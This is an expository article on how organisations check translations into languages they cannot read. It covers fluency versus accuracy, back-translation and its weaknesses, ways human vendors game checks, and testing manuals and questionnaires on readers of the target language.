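# How buyers verify translations in languages they do not know

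## Why a buyer cannot judge a translation by looking at it

Companies, public agencies and hospitals often pay for translations into languages that nobody on their staff can read. A farm machinery maker that sells a hay rake in twenty countries has to supply a manual in each country's language. Someone at the company must decide whether the manuals are fit to print, but may well be able to read only one or two of them.

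The English manual for one such rake has a sentence about fitting the lights. During this work, the electrical supply to the tractor "must not be connected". The Finnish manual has:

> Asentaessa valaistusjärjestelmää paikalleen traktorin virransyöttö ei saa olla liitettynä.

That is correct. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, a study of whether software notices errors in such manuals, also used an altered version:

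> Asentaessa valaistusjärjestelmää paikalleen traktorin virransyöttö saa olla liitettynä.

The two versions differ only in the word "ei", Finnish for "not". An operator who follows the altered sentence may work on the wiring with the power connected. Both versions are grammatical and have the same long words in the same order. They look equally good to someone who reads no Finnish, and in practice that person sees only one of them. A buyer who suspected this sentence could settle the question with a dictionary, but nothing on the page gives a reason to suspect it.

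The *source text* is the original, and the *target text* is its translation. The *buyer* is the person or organization that pays for the translation and cannot read the target text. The *vendor* is the agency, freelance translator or software provider that supplies the translation.

A buyer can spot some errors by looking, such as missing pages or the wrong alphabet. Finnish uses the same digits as English, so a patient buyer can also notice that a service interval of 30 hours has become 300. To find other errors, the buyer needs someone who reads the language, and checking a manual in 20 languages may take 20 such people. Manufacturers rarely have them, according to Oksanen, and often rely on the translation provider to check its own work.

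### Accuracy and fluency

*Accuracy* is whether the target text has the same meaning as the source text. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used scheme of translation errors, and W3C's list of its terms, *MQM Terminology*, defines accuracy strictly. The target text must reflect the meaning of the source text "with nothing added, deleted, or changed", apart from differences that the job's specifications allow. *Fluency* is whether the target text is well written in its own language, whatever it means. It includes grammar and standard usage.

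The Finnish sentence without "ei" ("not") is fluent but reverses the meaning of the original. A clumsy word-for-word version could have been accurate. Judging accuracy requires both texts and knowledge of both languages. Judging fluency requires only the translation, but the buyer cannot do that either without knowing Finnish. The buyer can ask someone who reads Finnish, perhaps a dealer in Tampere, to check the manual. If the dealer sees only the Finnish version, he or she can honestly say "it reads fine" about its fluency, and the buyer is likely to think the translation is accurate.

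Readers also assume on their own that a smooth translation is accurate. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* ("adequacy" is the research term for accuracy), Martindale and Carpuat (2018) showed American readers five machine translations into English and asked after each one how far they trusted the system. The fourth translation differed between groups. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 in the group that saw a clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 in the group that saw a smooth translation with the wrong meaning, even though those readers then saw a correct human translation of the same passage. That smaller drop was not significant against the control group. The study was a pilot with 89 usable responses and a single misleading example, and the researchers did not ask readers whether they had noticed that the machine and human translations contradicted each other.

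*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a more discouraging result. The researchers asked 452 visitors to a museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. Visitors saw her Spanish message with an English translation, rated the translation, and picked the photograph that matched. In one message she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which were on the floor near an elevator. The English version began "Write letters and signs", which fit a photograph of a wall of sticky notes much better. People with good Spanish spotted the errors. People with no Spanish spotted none, not even the clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed while the material was being prepared. The misleading translations sent people with little or no Spanish to the wrong photograph more often,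 and nobody's confidence fell measurably when the translation was bad. Only 63 of the visitors had no Spanish, so the study could have missed a weak effect. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these people relied on the translations because they did not know how else to proceed, not because they were convinced the translations were right.

Judging a translation by its fluency was more reasonable when machine translation was worse. In the 2016 system outputs from which Martindale and Carpuat took their examples, segments with low fluency generally had low accuracy too, and only about 1% of segments were both fluent and misleading, so clumsiness was a usable warning sign. Today a vendor can remove the clumsiness for almost nothing. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models revise translations of literary texts. In side-by-side comparisons,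 98% of people's preferences on fluency were for the revised version, but their preferences on accuracy were much more mixed. One of the models also rewrote its translations to improve them as texts, with an instruction to keep the meaning. By an automatic scoring method, fluency rose by 2.0 points and accuracy fell by 3.8.

In *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, Griebel and Underwood (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.04) between the two qualities in some 130,000 paragraphs of translated fiction. This evidence is weaker because both measures were rough stand-ins. Fluency, for instance, meant having the grammatical patterns of English novels published between 1800 and 1930.

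### Ways a translation can fail

The most dangerous errors reverse the meaning or drop part of it. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Google Translate on emergency department discharge instructions. One English instruction was to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning stop taking it, until the patient had spoken to their kidney doctor, but the Chinese translation instructed patients to keep taking it. Most of the translations in that test were acceptable, which is part of the problem, because people who keep seeing good output get no practice in doubting it. Omissions are at least as hard to see, because the remaining text can still make sense, as when "Lubricate all bearings after cleaning" loses its last two words.

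A wrong term can do as much harm as a missing "not". Between May 2006 and March 2007, surgeons in a German hospital fitted 47 consecutive patients with knee implants without cement, although the parts were designed for use with cement only. *Errors in handling and manufacturing of orthopaedic implants* (Fakler, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) attributes the mistake to the English label, which read "non-modular cemented" and which hospital staff took to mean "non-cemented". Staff did not notice the mistake even though the package contained German instructions, the cemented and cementless parts have visibly different surfaces, and a representative of the manufacturer attended operations. They realised it only about a year later, when boxes of the cementless version arrived with a German sticker reading "without cement". Thirty of the patients later had a second operation.

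Errors in register, the level of formality and tone, matter less in a manual. Finnish has a familiar and a formal way to tell someone to tighten a bolt ("kiristä" and "kiristäkää"), and a manual that switches between them looks careless but doesn't endanger anyone. In a consent form or a court letter, the wrong tone could affect how seriously people take the document.

A correct translation can also fail because its readers misunderstand it. Many of the 20 American clinicians whom Deng and colleagues interviewed ask patients to repeat the treatment plan back to them, because a patient may misunderstand even when the interpreter has said everything correctly. The knee-implant label was itself correct English. Comparing the source and target texts will not reveal such misunderstandings, or faults in the original, because an unsafe English instruction is still unsafe when accurately translated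 into Finnish.

Some deliveries are not translations at all. After the remnants of Typhoon Merbok struck western Alaska in September 2022, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate information about disaster aid into two Alaska Native languages, Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. Speakers of both told the local public radio station that the documents made no sense. The supposed Yup'ik for "State News Desk" meant "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain", according to KYUK's *Lost in translation* (2023). The linguist Gary Holton recognised whole phrases from a collection of Russian Far East folklore published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s. A brochure that should have been in Iñupiaq, which is written largely in Latin letters, was in the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of northeastern Canada. Inuktitut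 speakers could not understand it either.

In this case, the pages looked odd enough to make a non-reader uneasy, but he could not establish from their appearance that the text was worthless. Tom Kempton, a FEMA spokesman who reads neither language, told KYUK that his reaction to the Iñupiaq pages had been "What is this?" The documents still went up on the agency's website and out to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. FEMA took them off the site after the staff of two members of Congress complained.

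### Ten errors in a Finnish manual

Suppose a manufacturer pays a vendor to translate an English operator manual of 50,000 words, or 200 pages at 250 words a page, into Finnish. The translation reads well throughout, but ten sentences contain errors that could injure an operator or wreck the machine. One sentence is missing the word "ei" ("not"). Others might say "switch on" instead of "switch off", or "should" instead of "must".

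The buyer does not know where these sentences are or that there are ten of them, and cannot rule out zero or two hundred. At least 190 of the pages have no serious error, so a Finnish speaker who checks a few pages against the English and finds them accurate is probably right about those pages. If the translation's sentences average 15 words, 99.7% of them are free of serious errors, but an operator who follows one of the others can still get hurt.

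### Honest errors and gaming

The cause of the ten errors matters. An honest vendor makes mistakes where the English is ambiguous, the machinery is unfamiliar, or the translator is tired. These causes are unrelated to how the buyer will check the work, so if the buyer has a random sample of pages checked properly, the result is a fair, if rough, guide to the remaining pages.

A vendor who knows how the buyer checks a translation can arrange the work around the check. If the buyer always sends the first chapter to a Finnish engineer, the vendor can give that chapter to its best translator. If the buyer compares the numbers, the vendor can proofread only the numbers. The remaining errors are then in the parts the check does not cover, so a clean result is no guide to the rest of the manual. This is called *gaming* the check, which means improving its result without improving the quality the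 buyer wanted to measure. Fraud is the extreme case, but an honest vendor with a tight deadline also games the check in a small way by spending the last afternoon on whatever the buyer will look at.

A fluency check is the easiest kind for a bad translation to pass. If the manufacturer only asks the dealer in Tampere whether the manual reads well, the vendor can pass by machine-translating the English and having a language model polish the Finnish. The findings of Tan and colleagues suggest that this polish would do little to correct mistranslations.

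Buyers often cannot tell afterwards whether a vendor was careless or dishonest. High Country News called the Alaskan documents "potentially fraudulent", and the company refunded the $3,385.13 it had billed for them. The company's chief executive had declined to tell KYUK how the mistakes happened. It is hard to copy phrases from a folklore collection by accident, but the reporting does not establish who did it or whether the company knew. A dishonest vendor would have had little checking to evade anyway, since agency staff rarely review finished translations. A missing "ei" is even weaker evidence of intent, because carelessness and dishonesty would produce the same sentence.

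Any check must therefore be judged on whether it catches an honest vendor's mistakes and whether it catches a vendor who knows the check and works to pass it. Having an engineer read the first chapter may work reasonably well for honest mistakes, but it is close to useless against a vendor who is trying to pass the check.

People who depend on translations they cannot judge find ways to test them. Clinicians interviewed by Deng and colleagues asked interpreters to repeat back what they had told the patient, and watched patients' faces. Some also compared the length of the conversation with the length of the interpreter's report on it.

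A buyer of written translations can do more, given time and money. A second translator who has not seen the original can translate the Finnish back into English for the buyer to read. Finnish operators can read the manual and then explain or carry out its instructions. A second linguist can compare the two texts and report errors. High Country News reports that FEMA now requires a second review of all its translations. The buyer can have the linguist's reported errors counted and weighted into a score, with a pass mark in the contract. Software can compare the texts, or estimate the quality of the Finnish, at a small fraction of the cost of a linguist. The buyer can also check the vendor's references, certificates, test pieces and reputation, though much of that record comes from other buyers who could not read what they bought.

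## Back-translation by a second translator

A manufacturer with no Finnish speakers can check a Finnish manual by *back-translation*, which means hiring a second translator to put it back into English and comparing the result with the original. If the vendor dropped the "ei" from the sentence about the tractor's lights, the new English should read something like "may be connected" where the original has "must not be connected". The method appeals to buyers mainly because they can spot such errors without knowing the language.

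Back-translation would also have saved FEMA some embarrassment, because any honest Yup'ik speaker hired to translate the Alaskan documents back into English would have returned a page about a dog and a curtain.

### The procedure

The first translator produces the *forward translation*, which turns the source text into the target text. A back-translator who has not seen the original then translates the target text back into the source language. Someone who reads only the source language compares the result with the original and marks each place where the meaning seems to differ. The forward translator receives these marks as queries and either corrects the target text or explains why it is right. After heavy corrections, the buyer may order a second round, because corrections can introduce new errors.

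The back-translator works without the original because a person who knows that a sentence should contain "must not" will tend to see those words even if they are missing. The back-translator also has to deliberately leave awkward wording unpolished. Translators learn to write smoothly and to work out what a clumsy author meant, but both habits hide errors in the translation being checked. Bennett, in *Reviewing Translated Scales* (2022), quotes the instructions of ICON, a company that runs clinical trials. Under these instructions, back-translators need not deliver "a polished translation", but they should add a note about any error they find and say if they have worked on the text before.

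Not every client explains this. In *Don't fix bad translations*, a study of how translators discuss back-translation online, Bundgaard and Brøgger (2018) recall that one of them was asked to translate a Danish patient questionnaire into English, with no further instructions. The Danish contained a mistake equivalent to "whether the information was credibility". A translator who took this for an ordinary job would have written "credible", and the client would never have learned of the mistake in the Danish version, which patients were going to read. The World Health Organization's guidelines tell back-translators to aim for equivalent concepts rather than equivalent wording, but Bundgaard and Brøgger think this defeats the purpose of back-translation.

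GfK EU3C's *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation report* describes the use of back-translation in a survey that Eurofound, an EU agency, ran in 34 countries in 2011 and 2012. In the EU countries, two local translators independently translated the new questions, and a manager at the national survey company reviewed the drafts, which became one final version. A single spreadsheet held the English master, both drafts, the final version, the back-translation and a log of decisions. A separate agency, TranslateMedia, did the back-translations from a copy with the English master and the drafts hidden and locked. GfK EU3C, which coordinated the survey, compared the back-translations with the master and raised doubtful points with the national managers. Native speakers then checked most of the translations directly. Back-translation was thus one check among several. It covered only new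 and modified questions, and about half the questionnaire came from earlier rounds of the survey.

### Who asks for it

Makers of health questionnaires are among the heaviest users of back-translation. A drug trial may measure pain or tiredness by asking patients, and researchers can pool the answers from several countries only if the questions mean the same in every language. In 2005 a task force published a ten-step procedure for translating such questionnaires. Back-translation and its review are steps four and five, and interviews with patients come later. According to Bennett, most studies that validate translated questionnaires for clinical research build on the task force's document, but nobody knows how often researchers follow all ten steps. *Reviewing back translation reports of questionnaires* (Kulis, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) describes the practice of the cancer research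 organization EORTC and reports a general consensus among the main players that reviewing the back-translation is an important step.

Ethics boards, the committees that approve research on people, often require back-translation too, according to a translator in one of the forums that Bundgaard and Brøgger studied. Klotz, Swider and Kwon (2023) note in *Back-translation practices in organizational research* that it is the dominant way to translate questionnaires in organizational psychology. *Survey Translation and Back Translation*, Innovations for Poverty Action's guidance for field survey researchers, presents it as quality control before data collection begins. Half of the 1,301 translators who answered an online poll in 2015 had at some time been asked for a back-translation.

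Specialists in international surveys have been moving away from back-translation. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines recommend team translation, in which two or more translators produce parallel drafts, the team refines them in a meeting, and the researchers test the result on respondents. Many researchers now prefer this approach, according to Trust Magazine, partly because a team can fix a faulty sentence, while a back-translation can at best reveal it. But a buyer who cannot read the language cannot follow the team's discussion and has to trust the result, which is probably one reason back-translation is still used.

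People who use back-translation vary widely in how much other checking they do. *Instrument translation process*, a review of 47 studies in which researchers translated questionnaires, found that 38 used back-translation and that 13 of those did no further testing.

### Brislin's experiments on Guam

Back-translation was in use before the paper that made it famous. In a study published in 1963, Fink needed a questionnaire in Lao but could find nobody competent to translate it from English. Fink had it translated into Thai, then from Thai into Lao, and then back by the same route. Some of the resulting English differed significantly from the original, and Fink revised the original as well as checking the translations. Coulthard (2013), a medical translator, recounts this episode in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, a doctoral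 thesis that criticizes the method at length.

The usual reference is Brislin (1970), *Back-translation for cross-cultural research*, which Coulthard found cited by 1,765 works on Google Scholar in 2011. Brislin, a psychologist, had 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays between English and ten other languages, among them Chamorro, Palauan and Korean. The essays covered art, child rearing, and race and intelligence, with an easier and a harder essay on each subject. Brislin dropped a third level of difficulty because the translators, who were students, could not start on those essays. Subject, difficulty and language all significantly affected translation quality.

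The paper's lasting contribution was five criteria for deciding whether a translation is equivalent to its original. Under criterion 1, raters who know only one language compare the original with the back-translation and write down every difference that would change the meaning for a reader. The buyer of the Finnish manual who orders a back-translation is applying this criterion. To check whether the raters agree, Brislin proposed measuring whether their error counts rise and fall together and how often they mark exactly the same errors. Under criterion 2, bilingual raters compare the original with the translation itself. Brislin considered this the more direct test, since it involves the text that people will actually read, but it requires bilingual raters, whom the buyer doesn't have. Criteria 3 to 5 concern how readers respond to the text.

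Brislin gave three reasons why a back-translation might match the original perfectly even if the translation is poor. Both translators may habitually pair words that are not really equivalent, such as "amigo" and "friend". The back-translator may make sense of a poor translation. Or the forward translator may have kept the grammar of the source language, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless to people who know only the target language.

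Coulthard adds that the translators on Guam were amateurs whose English was often weak, and concludes that the method detects poor language skills but cannot evaluate the quality of competent work. That may be a fair description, but the limitation matters less to buyers than to translators, because buyers often don't know whether the vendor's translator is competent and the method can help them find out.

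### Errors that vanish on the way back

*Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, by Dept, gives an example from an international survey that asked how successful the police were at catching people who commit house burglaries. In English, "house burglaries" includes burglaries of flats, but the literal Slovak translation covered only houses. A back-translator would have put the Slovak phrase into English as "house burglaries", which matches the original perfectly. Translating word for word in both directions cannot reveal the difference in meaning. Dept co-founded cApStAn, a company that sells other kinds of translation check, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting the author.

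English also has one word, "you", where many languages have a formal and an informal one. If a questionnaire addresses elderly patients as if they were children, its back-translation will have the same "you" as that of a polite one. In the hay rake manual, the informal "kiristä" and the formal "kiristäkää" both come back as "tighten". The buyer could ask the back-translator to note the level of formality, but would first have to know that Finnish makes the distinction.

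Other errors don't show up in the back-translation because a skilled back-translator corrects them. In Bennett's example, from a training document for medical professionals, the forward translator rendered "onset" in "the onset of the disease" as the Portuguese "surgimento", roughly "appearance", where doctors would write "início". The back-translator evidently understood the intended meaning and wrote "onset", so the back-translation matched the original at the word that was wrong in the Portuguese. Bennett thinks the error would have done little harm, since staff would have understood the sentence anyway.

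The same helpfulness could do a lot of harm in a machinery manual. A back-translator who knows something about tractors might read a Finnish sentence that permits work on the wiring with the power connected, assume it is a typing error, and write "must not be connected" instead. The more absurd a dangerous error is, the more likely a sensible person is to correct it without thinking. ICON asks for notes because these corrections appear only in the English text, while operators in Finland will read the uncorrected Finnish.

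cApStAn has a neat example from school tests. If the ordinary word for "hexagon" in some language means "six-sided figure", a faithful translation of "How many sides does a hexagon have?" gives away the answer. A back-translator who writes "six-sided figure" will expose the problem. One who writes "hexagon", which is also the right English word, will hide it. The buyer's chance of finding out depends on a choice that most translators would make without a second thought.

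Bennett also examined the published Portuguese version of a 36-question health survey, which had gone through two forward translations, two back-translations and a pilot test. A professional reviewer who read only the Portuguese still found more than 30 errors, mostly in grammar, punctuation and choice of words. For instance, "poor" health had become "weak" health, which is not how people describe it in Portuguese, but nobody comparing the two words in English would be concerned. A few errors should have been visible in a back-translation. "How much of the time" patients had felt a certain way had become "how long", and a new back-translation that Bennett obtained showed the difference clearly. Bennett chose this survey after receiving a shorter version as a patient and finding it awkward, so its error count is weak evidence about the average questionnaire. The case does show that elementary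 mistakes can remain after the whole procedure.

### False alarms

The same Portuguese survey contains a good translation that looks like a mistake in back-translation. The original gives bowling and golf as examples of moderate activity, but the Portuguese version uses cycling and swimming because few people in Portugal bowl or play golf. Someone who compares the original with the back-translation will see that the sports have changed, and insisting on a literal translation would make the questionnaire worse.

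A buyer can reduce such alarms by asking the forward translator to list deliberate changes in advance, but ordinary differences in wording will remain. The Finnish manual has about 3,300 sentences, and nearly all will come back slightly different. If a careful comparer queries only one accurate sentence in fifty, there will still be about 66 needless queries, against ten real errors at most. The vendor answers most queries with "this is the normal expression in Finnish", which is true, and after forty such answers the buyer is unlikely to argue.

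Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), studied how this works out in practice, using the records of the European Quality of Life Survey. Additional people repeated the comparison between the English original and the back-translations, and Behr set their results against those of the official comparison. Native speakers also checked the actual translations, which made it possible to see what the comparison had missed. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, later presented three examples from the study:

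| Original English | Back-translation | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning) | election campaigning | A real error, and the comparison exposed it |
| I have felt downhearted and depressed | I've felt low and depressed | A real error, and the comparison hid it |
| a club, society or an association | an association, a collective or a federation | No error, but the comparison suggested one |

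The hidden error in the table was the German word "depressiv", which points more strongly to clinical illness than "depressed" does in everyday English. Across the survey, Behr found that back-translation uncovered some problems but also caused quite a few false alarms and left many problems hidden. The results also depended on who compared the texts, since different people flagged different presumed flaws. This last finding is the most awkward for a buyer, because comparing two English texts is supposed to be the easy part that needs no linguist.

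### How much it improves a translation

Back-translation left most problems uncorrected when Behr and a colleague, Michael Braun, tested it on German translations of English survey questions. The initial translations had 29 problems, including mistranslations and poor wording. Of these, 22 remained after a simple back-translation procedure and correction, and none remained after a team separately reviewed the same initial translations. Both revised versions then went to respondents in Germany in a week-long web survey in November 2020, and Behr (2022) published the data on 972 of them in *Back translation vs. team translation approach*.

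If back-translation caught errors in the Finnish manual at that rate, it would find two or three of the ten. The true figure for dangerous errors could be a good deal higher, because a missing "not" is much easier to spot in English than clumsy wording. But the people who compared the German questions had only a short questionnaire to check, and fatigue from checking 200 pages would probably lower the figure somewhat.

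The remaining problems had surprisingly little effect on the survey. The researchers tried 15 questions in both versions, and five drew significantly different answers. The researchers could clearly attribute only one of those differences to a leftover error.

Epstein, Osborne and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with patients in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire* (2015). They produced four French versions of an English questionnaire, with and without back-translation and with and without review by an expert committee, and randomly assigned them to 1,168 people with rheumatoid arthritis, 2,368 with chronic renal failure and 538 with diabetes. Fifteen bilingual people also compared the versions with the English and gave the highest rankings to those the committee had reviewed (P = 0.0026, meaning that so large a difference would rarely arise by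 chance). But all four versions performed about equally well on the usual statistical tests of the patients' answers. Epstein and colleagues conclude that back-translation had a "moderate impact", while the committee helped to make the content accurate.

The patients' answers are limited evidence, because they also did not distinguish the versions made with a committee from those made without one, although the bilingual judges could tell the difference. Statistics of this kind seem rather insensitive to translation errors. A questionnaire's results are averaged over many questions and respondents, so one odd word has little effect. In a manual, an operator may depend on one sentence about the wiring, and no averaging reduces the effect of an error there. The judges' ranking is therefore the better guide here, and it favors people who can read both languages.

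Coulthard's evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. Two experienced medical translators each translated an English health questionnaire into Portuguese, then worked towards a joint version, discussing difficulties as they went. A back-translation of one preliminary draft found no problems they had not already discussed, and missed many that they had. Coulthard calls this a demonstration rather than a scientific experiment. A second demonstration, with a simpler procedure, failed to produce an acceptable translation because one of the translators was, in Coulthard's words, "either not expert or not professional".

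Coulthard, who reads Portuguese and could see that the work was bad, takes the failure as further proof that everything depends on expert translators. A buyer who could not read Portuguese would have had two translations from two apparently qualified vendors and no idea that one was unusable. That buyer would need a way to recognize an expert before the advice to hire one could help.

### The case for keeping it

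Translators disagree about back-translation. In the posts that Bundgaard and Brøgger collected, some translators said they hate it, and one compared it to judging a translation with a spelling checker. Others had found it "tremendously useful" with clients who understood its limits. One wrote that on many projects it had caught errors the usual checks had missed, including errors in the original text that nobody had noticed. For example, a back-translator who has to put a muddled Finnish instruction into plain English may reveal that the original English instruction was also muddled.

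Critics usually reply that a second linguist who reads both texts would find more errors for the same money or less. They are probably right about the number of errors. But the buyer has to trust the linguist's judgment, whereas a buyer with a back-translation can read it, point to "may be connected" and demand an explanation. Few other checks let someone who knows no Finnish find a specific error without relying on another person's opinion of the translation, although the buyer still has to trust the back-translator to render it accurately.

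Back-translation also leaves a record that people who can't read the translation can audit. An ethics board may have to approve a consent form in Hmong, or a regulator may ask five years later how a drug company knew that its patients had understood the questions. Both can check a file that contains the original, the back-translation, and each query and correction. The European Quality of Life Survey kept such files as spreadsheets with logbook columns. Dept calls the result "an illusory sense of control", which is a fair criticism of buyers who treat a clean file as proof of an accurate translation. Still, a log of 40 queries and what was done about each is better evidence of care than a vendor's assurance.

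### How a vendor can pass

The simplest way for a forward translator to game a back-translation is to follow the English word for word so that it comes back intact, which hardly feels like cheating. One translator in the forums had noticed colleagues doing this, with results that sometimes meant nothing in the target language. Another admitted that he might translate differently if he expected a back-translation, and saw that this would weaken the check. Bennett gives an example of how such a translation can pass, whatever the translator's motive. "Self-care" became "cuidados próprios", literally "own care", which is wrong in Portuguese but was translated back as "self-care". The check therefore encourages honest but anxious translators, as well as dishonest ones, to translate in a way that makes the text worse for its readers.

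A second weakness is that people can pressure the back-translator. Two translators in the forums reported that clients had asked them to change a back-translation so that it matched the original. One of these clients complained constantly that the back-translations did not use "exactly the same wording as the original text". Both translators refused, and one pointed out that the change would not improve the forward translation. These clients were undermining their own check, apparently out of ignorance. A vendor that wants to deliver a back-translation with no discrepancies has more reason to make the same request, and some translators will agree to it. Bundgaard and Brøgger drew on 18 discussion threads from two websites, and many of their quotations come from just two long threads, so their study shows that such requests occur but not how common they are.

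The back-translator may also look up the source text. Many English manuals are on the manufacturer's website, and a translator who meets an obscure Finnish term for a gearbox part has good reason to search for the English one. The European survey's locked columns kept the English master out of the file, but locking columns can't stop a translator from finding a source text that is published online.

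A back-translation is much easier to manipulate when one vendor supplies both directions. Agencies sell the two together, and buyers like having one contract and one invoice. The agency then chooses the back-translator, sees the back-translation before the buyer does, and can correct whatever looks bad. It may also correct the Finnish translation, as the buyer wants, but correcting only the English is quicker and gives the buyer the same clean comparison. The agency can even produce a back-translation without having anyone read the Finnish. It can take the buyer's own English manual, change "must not be connected" to "should never be connected", and replace some other words with synonyms, because an exact match might make the buyer suspicious. The result would pass the comparison whatever the Finnish text contained.

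Separate contracts remove the worst of this. The buyer can hire a back-translator who has no dealings with the vendor, explain what the job is for, ask for a note on anything odd, and have the text delivered directly. The separation tends to break down under time pressure. In the European survey, TranslateMedia began as the independent back-translator. After the pilot, it also translated the late changes to the questionnaire into all the local languages, and the national managers checked its work.

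Even with an independent back-translator, the vendor still settles most queries. If the buyer says that "may be connected" looks wrong, an honest vendor will find the missing "ei" and apologize. A dishonest or merely defensive one can reply that the Finnish is fine and the back-translator misread it, and the buyer cannot tell who is right. A sensible buyer will send the disputed sentence to a third person who reads Finnish, without saying which side wrote what. This costs little for one sentence but adds up quickly for 66.

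No contract stops the vendor from translating word for word. If the buyer has asked for such notes, the back-translator can report that the Finnish is stiff or strange. But the back-translator knows what a manual is supposed to mean and is used to puzzling out bad sentences, so can work out some that a farmer in Finland who has just bought a hay rake may give up on.

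## Testing the translation on people who read only that language

To find out whether Finnish farmers can follow a translated manual, a buyer can give it to one who reads no English. The farmer cannot judge whether the translation matches the English, but can explain the instructions or carry them out. The buyer then compares the explanation or the result with the original.

Three of Brislin's five criteria test a translation on people who read only that language, while the first two have raters compare texts. Readers answer questions about the translation under criterion 3, carry out a task using it under criterion 4, and fill in a questionnaire under criterion 5. Brislin thought criteria 4 and 5 were the most important part of the research on Guam. According to Coulthard, researchers who translate health questionnaires rarely use criteria 3 and 4 today.

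### Brislin's three tests of readers

Two Chamorro and two Palauan speakers each read ten translations of the harder essay on child rearing. They answered questions about eight facts in each translation and pointed to where they had found them. Two people at Pennsylvania State University answered the same questions from the English back-translations. Readers of the translations made an average of 1.7 errors per essay, compared with 2.0 for readers of the back-translations.

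The average error counts were close, but the number of errors that raters marked in a back-translation was almost uncorrelated (−0.02) with the number that readers made when answering questions about the translation itself. Brislin suggested that the questions may have been too easy to separate good translations from bad. The readers also answered questions about the same essay ten times, so they probably knew most of the answers by the third version.

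For criterion 4, thirty islanders assembled a picture from blue and green pieces of paper, colors Brislin chose because Palauan has one word for both. Half followed English instructions, and the rest followed instructions in Chamorro, Palauan or Kusaien. Nobody made more than one of the eight possible mistakes. Few mistakes were likely, because the instructions came from some of the best translators and their back-translations had no errors. Brislin did not test whether a bad translation would lead people to assemble the picture incorrectly.

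Criterion 5 used a questionnaire about people's wish to appear in a good light. Brislin randomly divided 80 bilingual students into four groups of 20. One group answered in English and one in Chamorro, while the other two switched language with every question, one starting in English and the other in Chamorro. Because the groups differed only by chance, a large difference in their answers would have suggested a problem with the translation. The group averages were very close, ranging from 13.95 to 14.45 "true" answers.

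Translating and revising the questionnaire took more than 200 hours. During that time, Brislin played a recording of one version to ten Chamorro speakers who could not read their own language, then changed the text again. Brislin concluded that a translation needs to be tried on readers even when the back-translation has no errors.

### A helicopter manual in Vietnamese

Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, gave each of 68 Vietnamese airmen one of three translations of a helicopter maintenance manual, including bad ones, and asked ten questions about it. The men could consult the text while answering. The average scores for the three translations were 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6. A Vietnamese linguist had ranked the translations in the same order, and counting the errors in their back-translations had given the same ranking. No group answered the questions from the English,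 so it is unclear how much translation lowered the best version's score.

The researchers then had three-man crews make a difficult 12-step adjustment to a helicopter engine. American sergeants watched and recorded a major error if a crew could not go on or if they had to step in. Each translation went to six crews:

| Crew and text | Steps without error | Steps with a major error |
|---|---|---|
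| Vietnamese, supervised translation | 73.1% | 5.6% |
| Vietnamese, freelance translation | 40.3% | 4.2% |
| Vietnamese, commercial translation | 11.0% | 37.0% |
| Vietnamese, original English | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| American, original English | 73.2% | 0.0% |

For the supervised translation, two translators worked separately and then agreed on a joint version, which a consultant revised. A Washington translation company produced the commercial translation for a fixed fee, without a review or a glossary from the researchers, which is roughly what many buyers order. The airmen did better with the English manual than with the commercial translation. One crew could not follow that translation at all, and the table leaves out that crew's results.

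Two bilingual readers, one of them an expert in helicopter maintenance, looked at a commercial translation and called it "pretty good". Most of the airmen asked about the best translation disliked it because it used unfamiliar Vietnamese terms. A buyer who relied on either opinion would have chosen badly.

Sinaiko and Brislin rank back-translation as the cheapest of the three methods. The most expensive is having readers perform the task, which takes a helicopter, trained crews and expert observers. But the sergeants who observed did not need to know any Vietnamese. A hay rake maker already has the equipment, and could send an English-speaking mechanic to watch two Finnish farmers assemble a rake from the translated instructions.

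### Asking patients what a question means

A patient who misunderstands a question on a health questionnaire still ticks a box, so an observer can't tell from the answer that anything went wrong. Translators therefore interview patients about what each question means to them, a step called *cognitive debriefing*. McKown, Arnold and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI within COA linguistic validation and eCOA migration processes*, describe these interviews as part of the accepted method for clinical trials and advise against having AI conduct them.

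Schoua-Glusberg and Villar (2014), in *Assessing Translated Questions via Cognitive Testing*, give examples from Spanish speakers in the United States. "Smoking is physically addictive" was correctly translated as "Fumar causa adicción física", but some people thought it meant that the body gets addicted to moving the arm to and from the mouth, and others answered without being sure what "adicción" meant. In another survey, "droga investigacional", for "investigational drug", made a few Mexican respondents think of street drugs. A back-translator would probably have returned the original English in both cases.

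Interviews can also reveal problems in the original. Several Spanish speakers asked interviewers to repeat a long question about planning for terrorist attacks. The designers realized only then that the English version, which they had never tested, was too complicated.

Schoua-Glusberg and Villar recommend interviewing people who resemble the eventual readers and, if possible, do not know the source language, because bilingual people may be more tolerant of foreign-sounding phrases. Brislin's questionnaire experiment has this weakness because it needed bilingual students.

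The samples are usually small. *Translation and Linguistic Validation of Outcome Instruments for Traumatic Brain Injury Research* describes interviews with three to five patients, after a trial on three to five healthy people. If one reader in five misunderstands a question, five interviews have a 67% chance of including such a reader. If one in twenty does, the chance is 23%. Some projects interview more people. *German translation of the Alberta context tool* reports interviews with 39 people in six nursing homes. The team reconsidered any question that at least two interviewees had misunderstood, and one version of the questionnaire needed three rounds.

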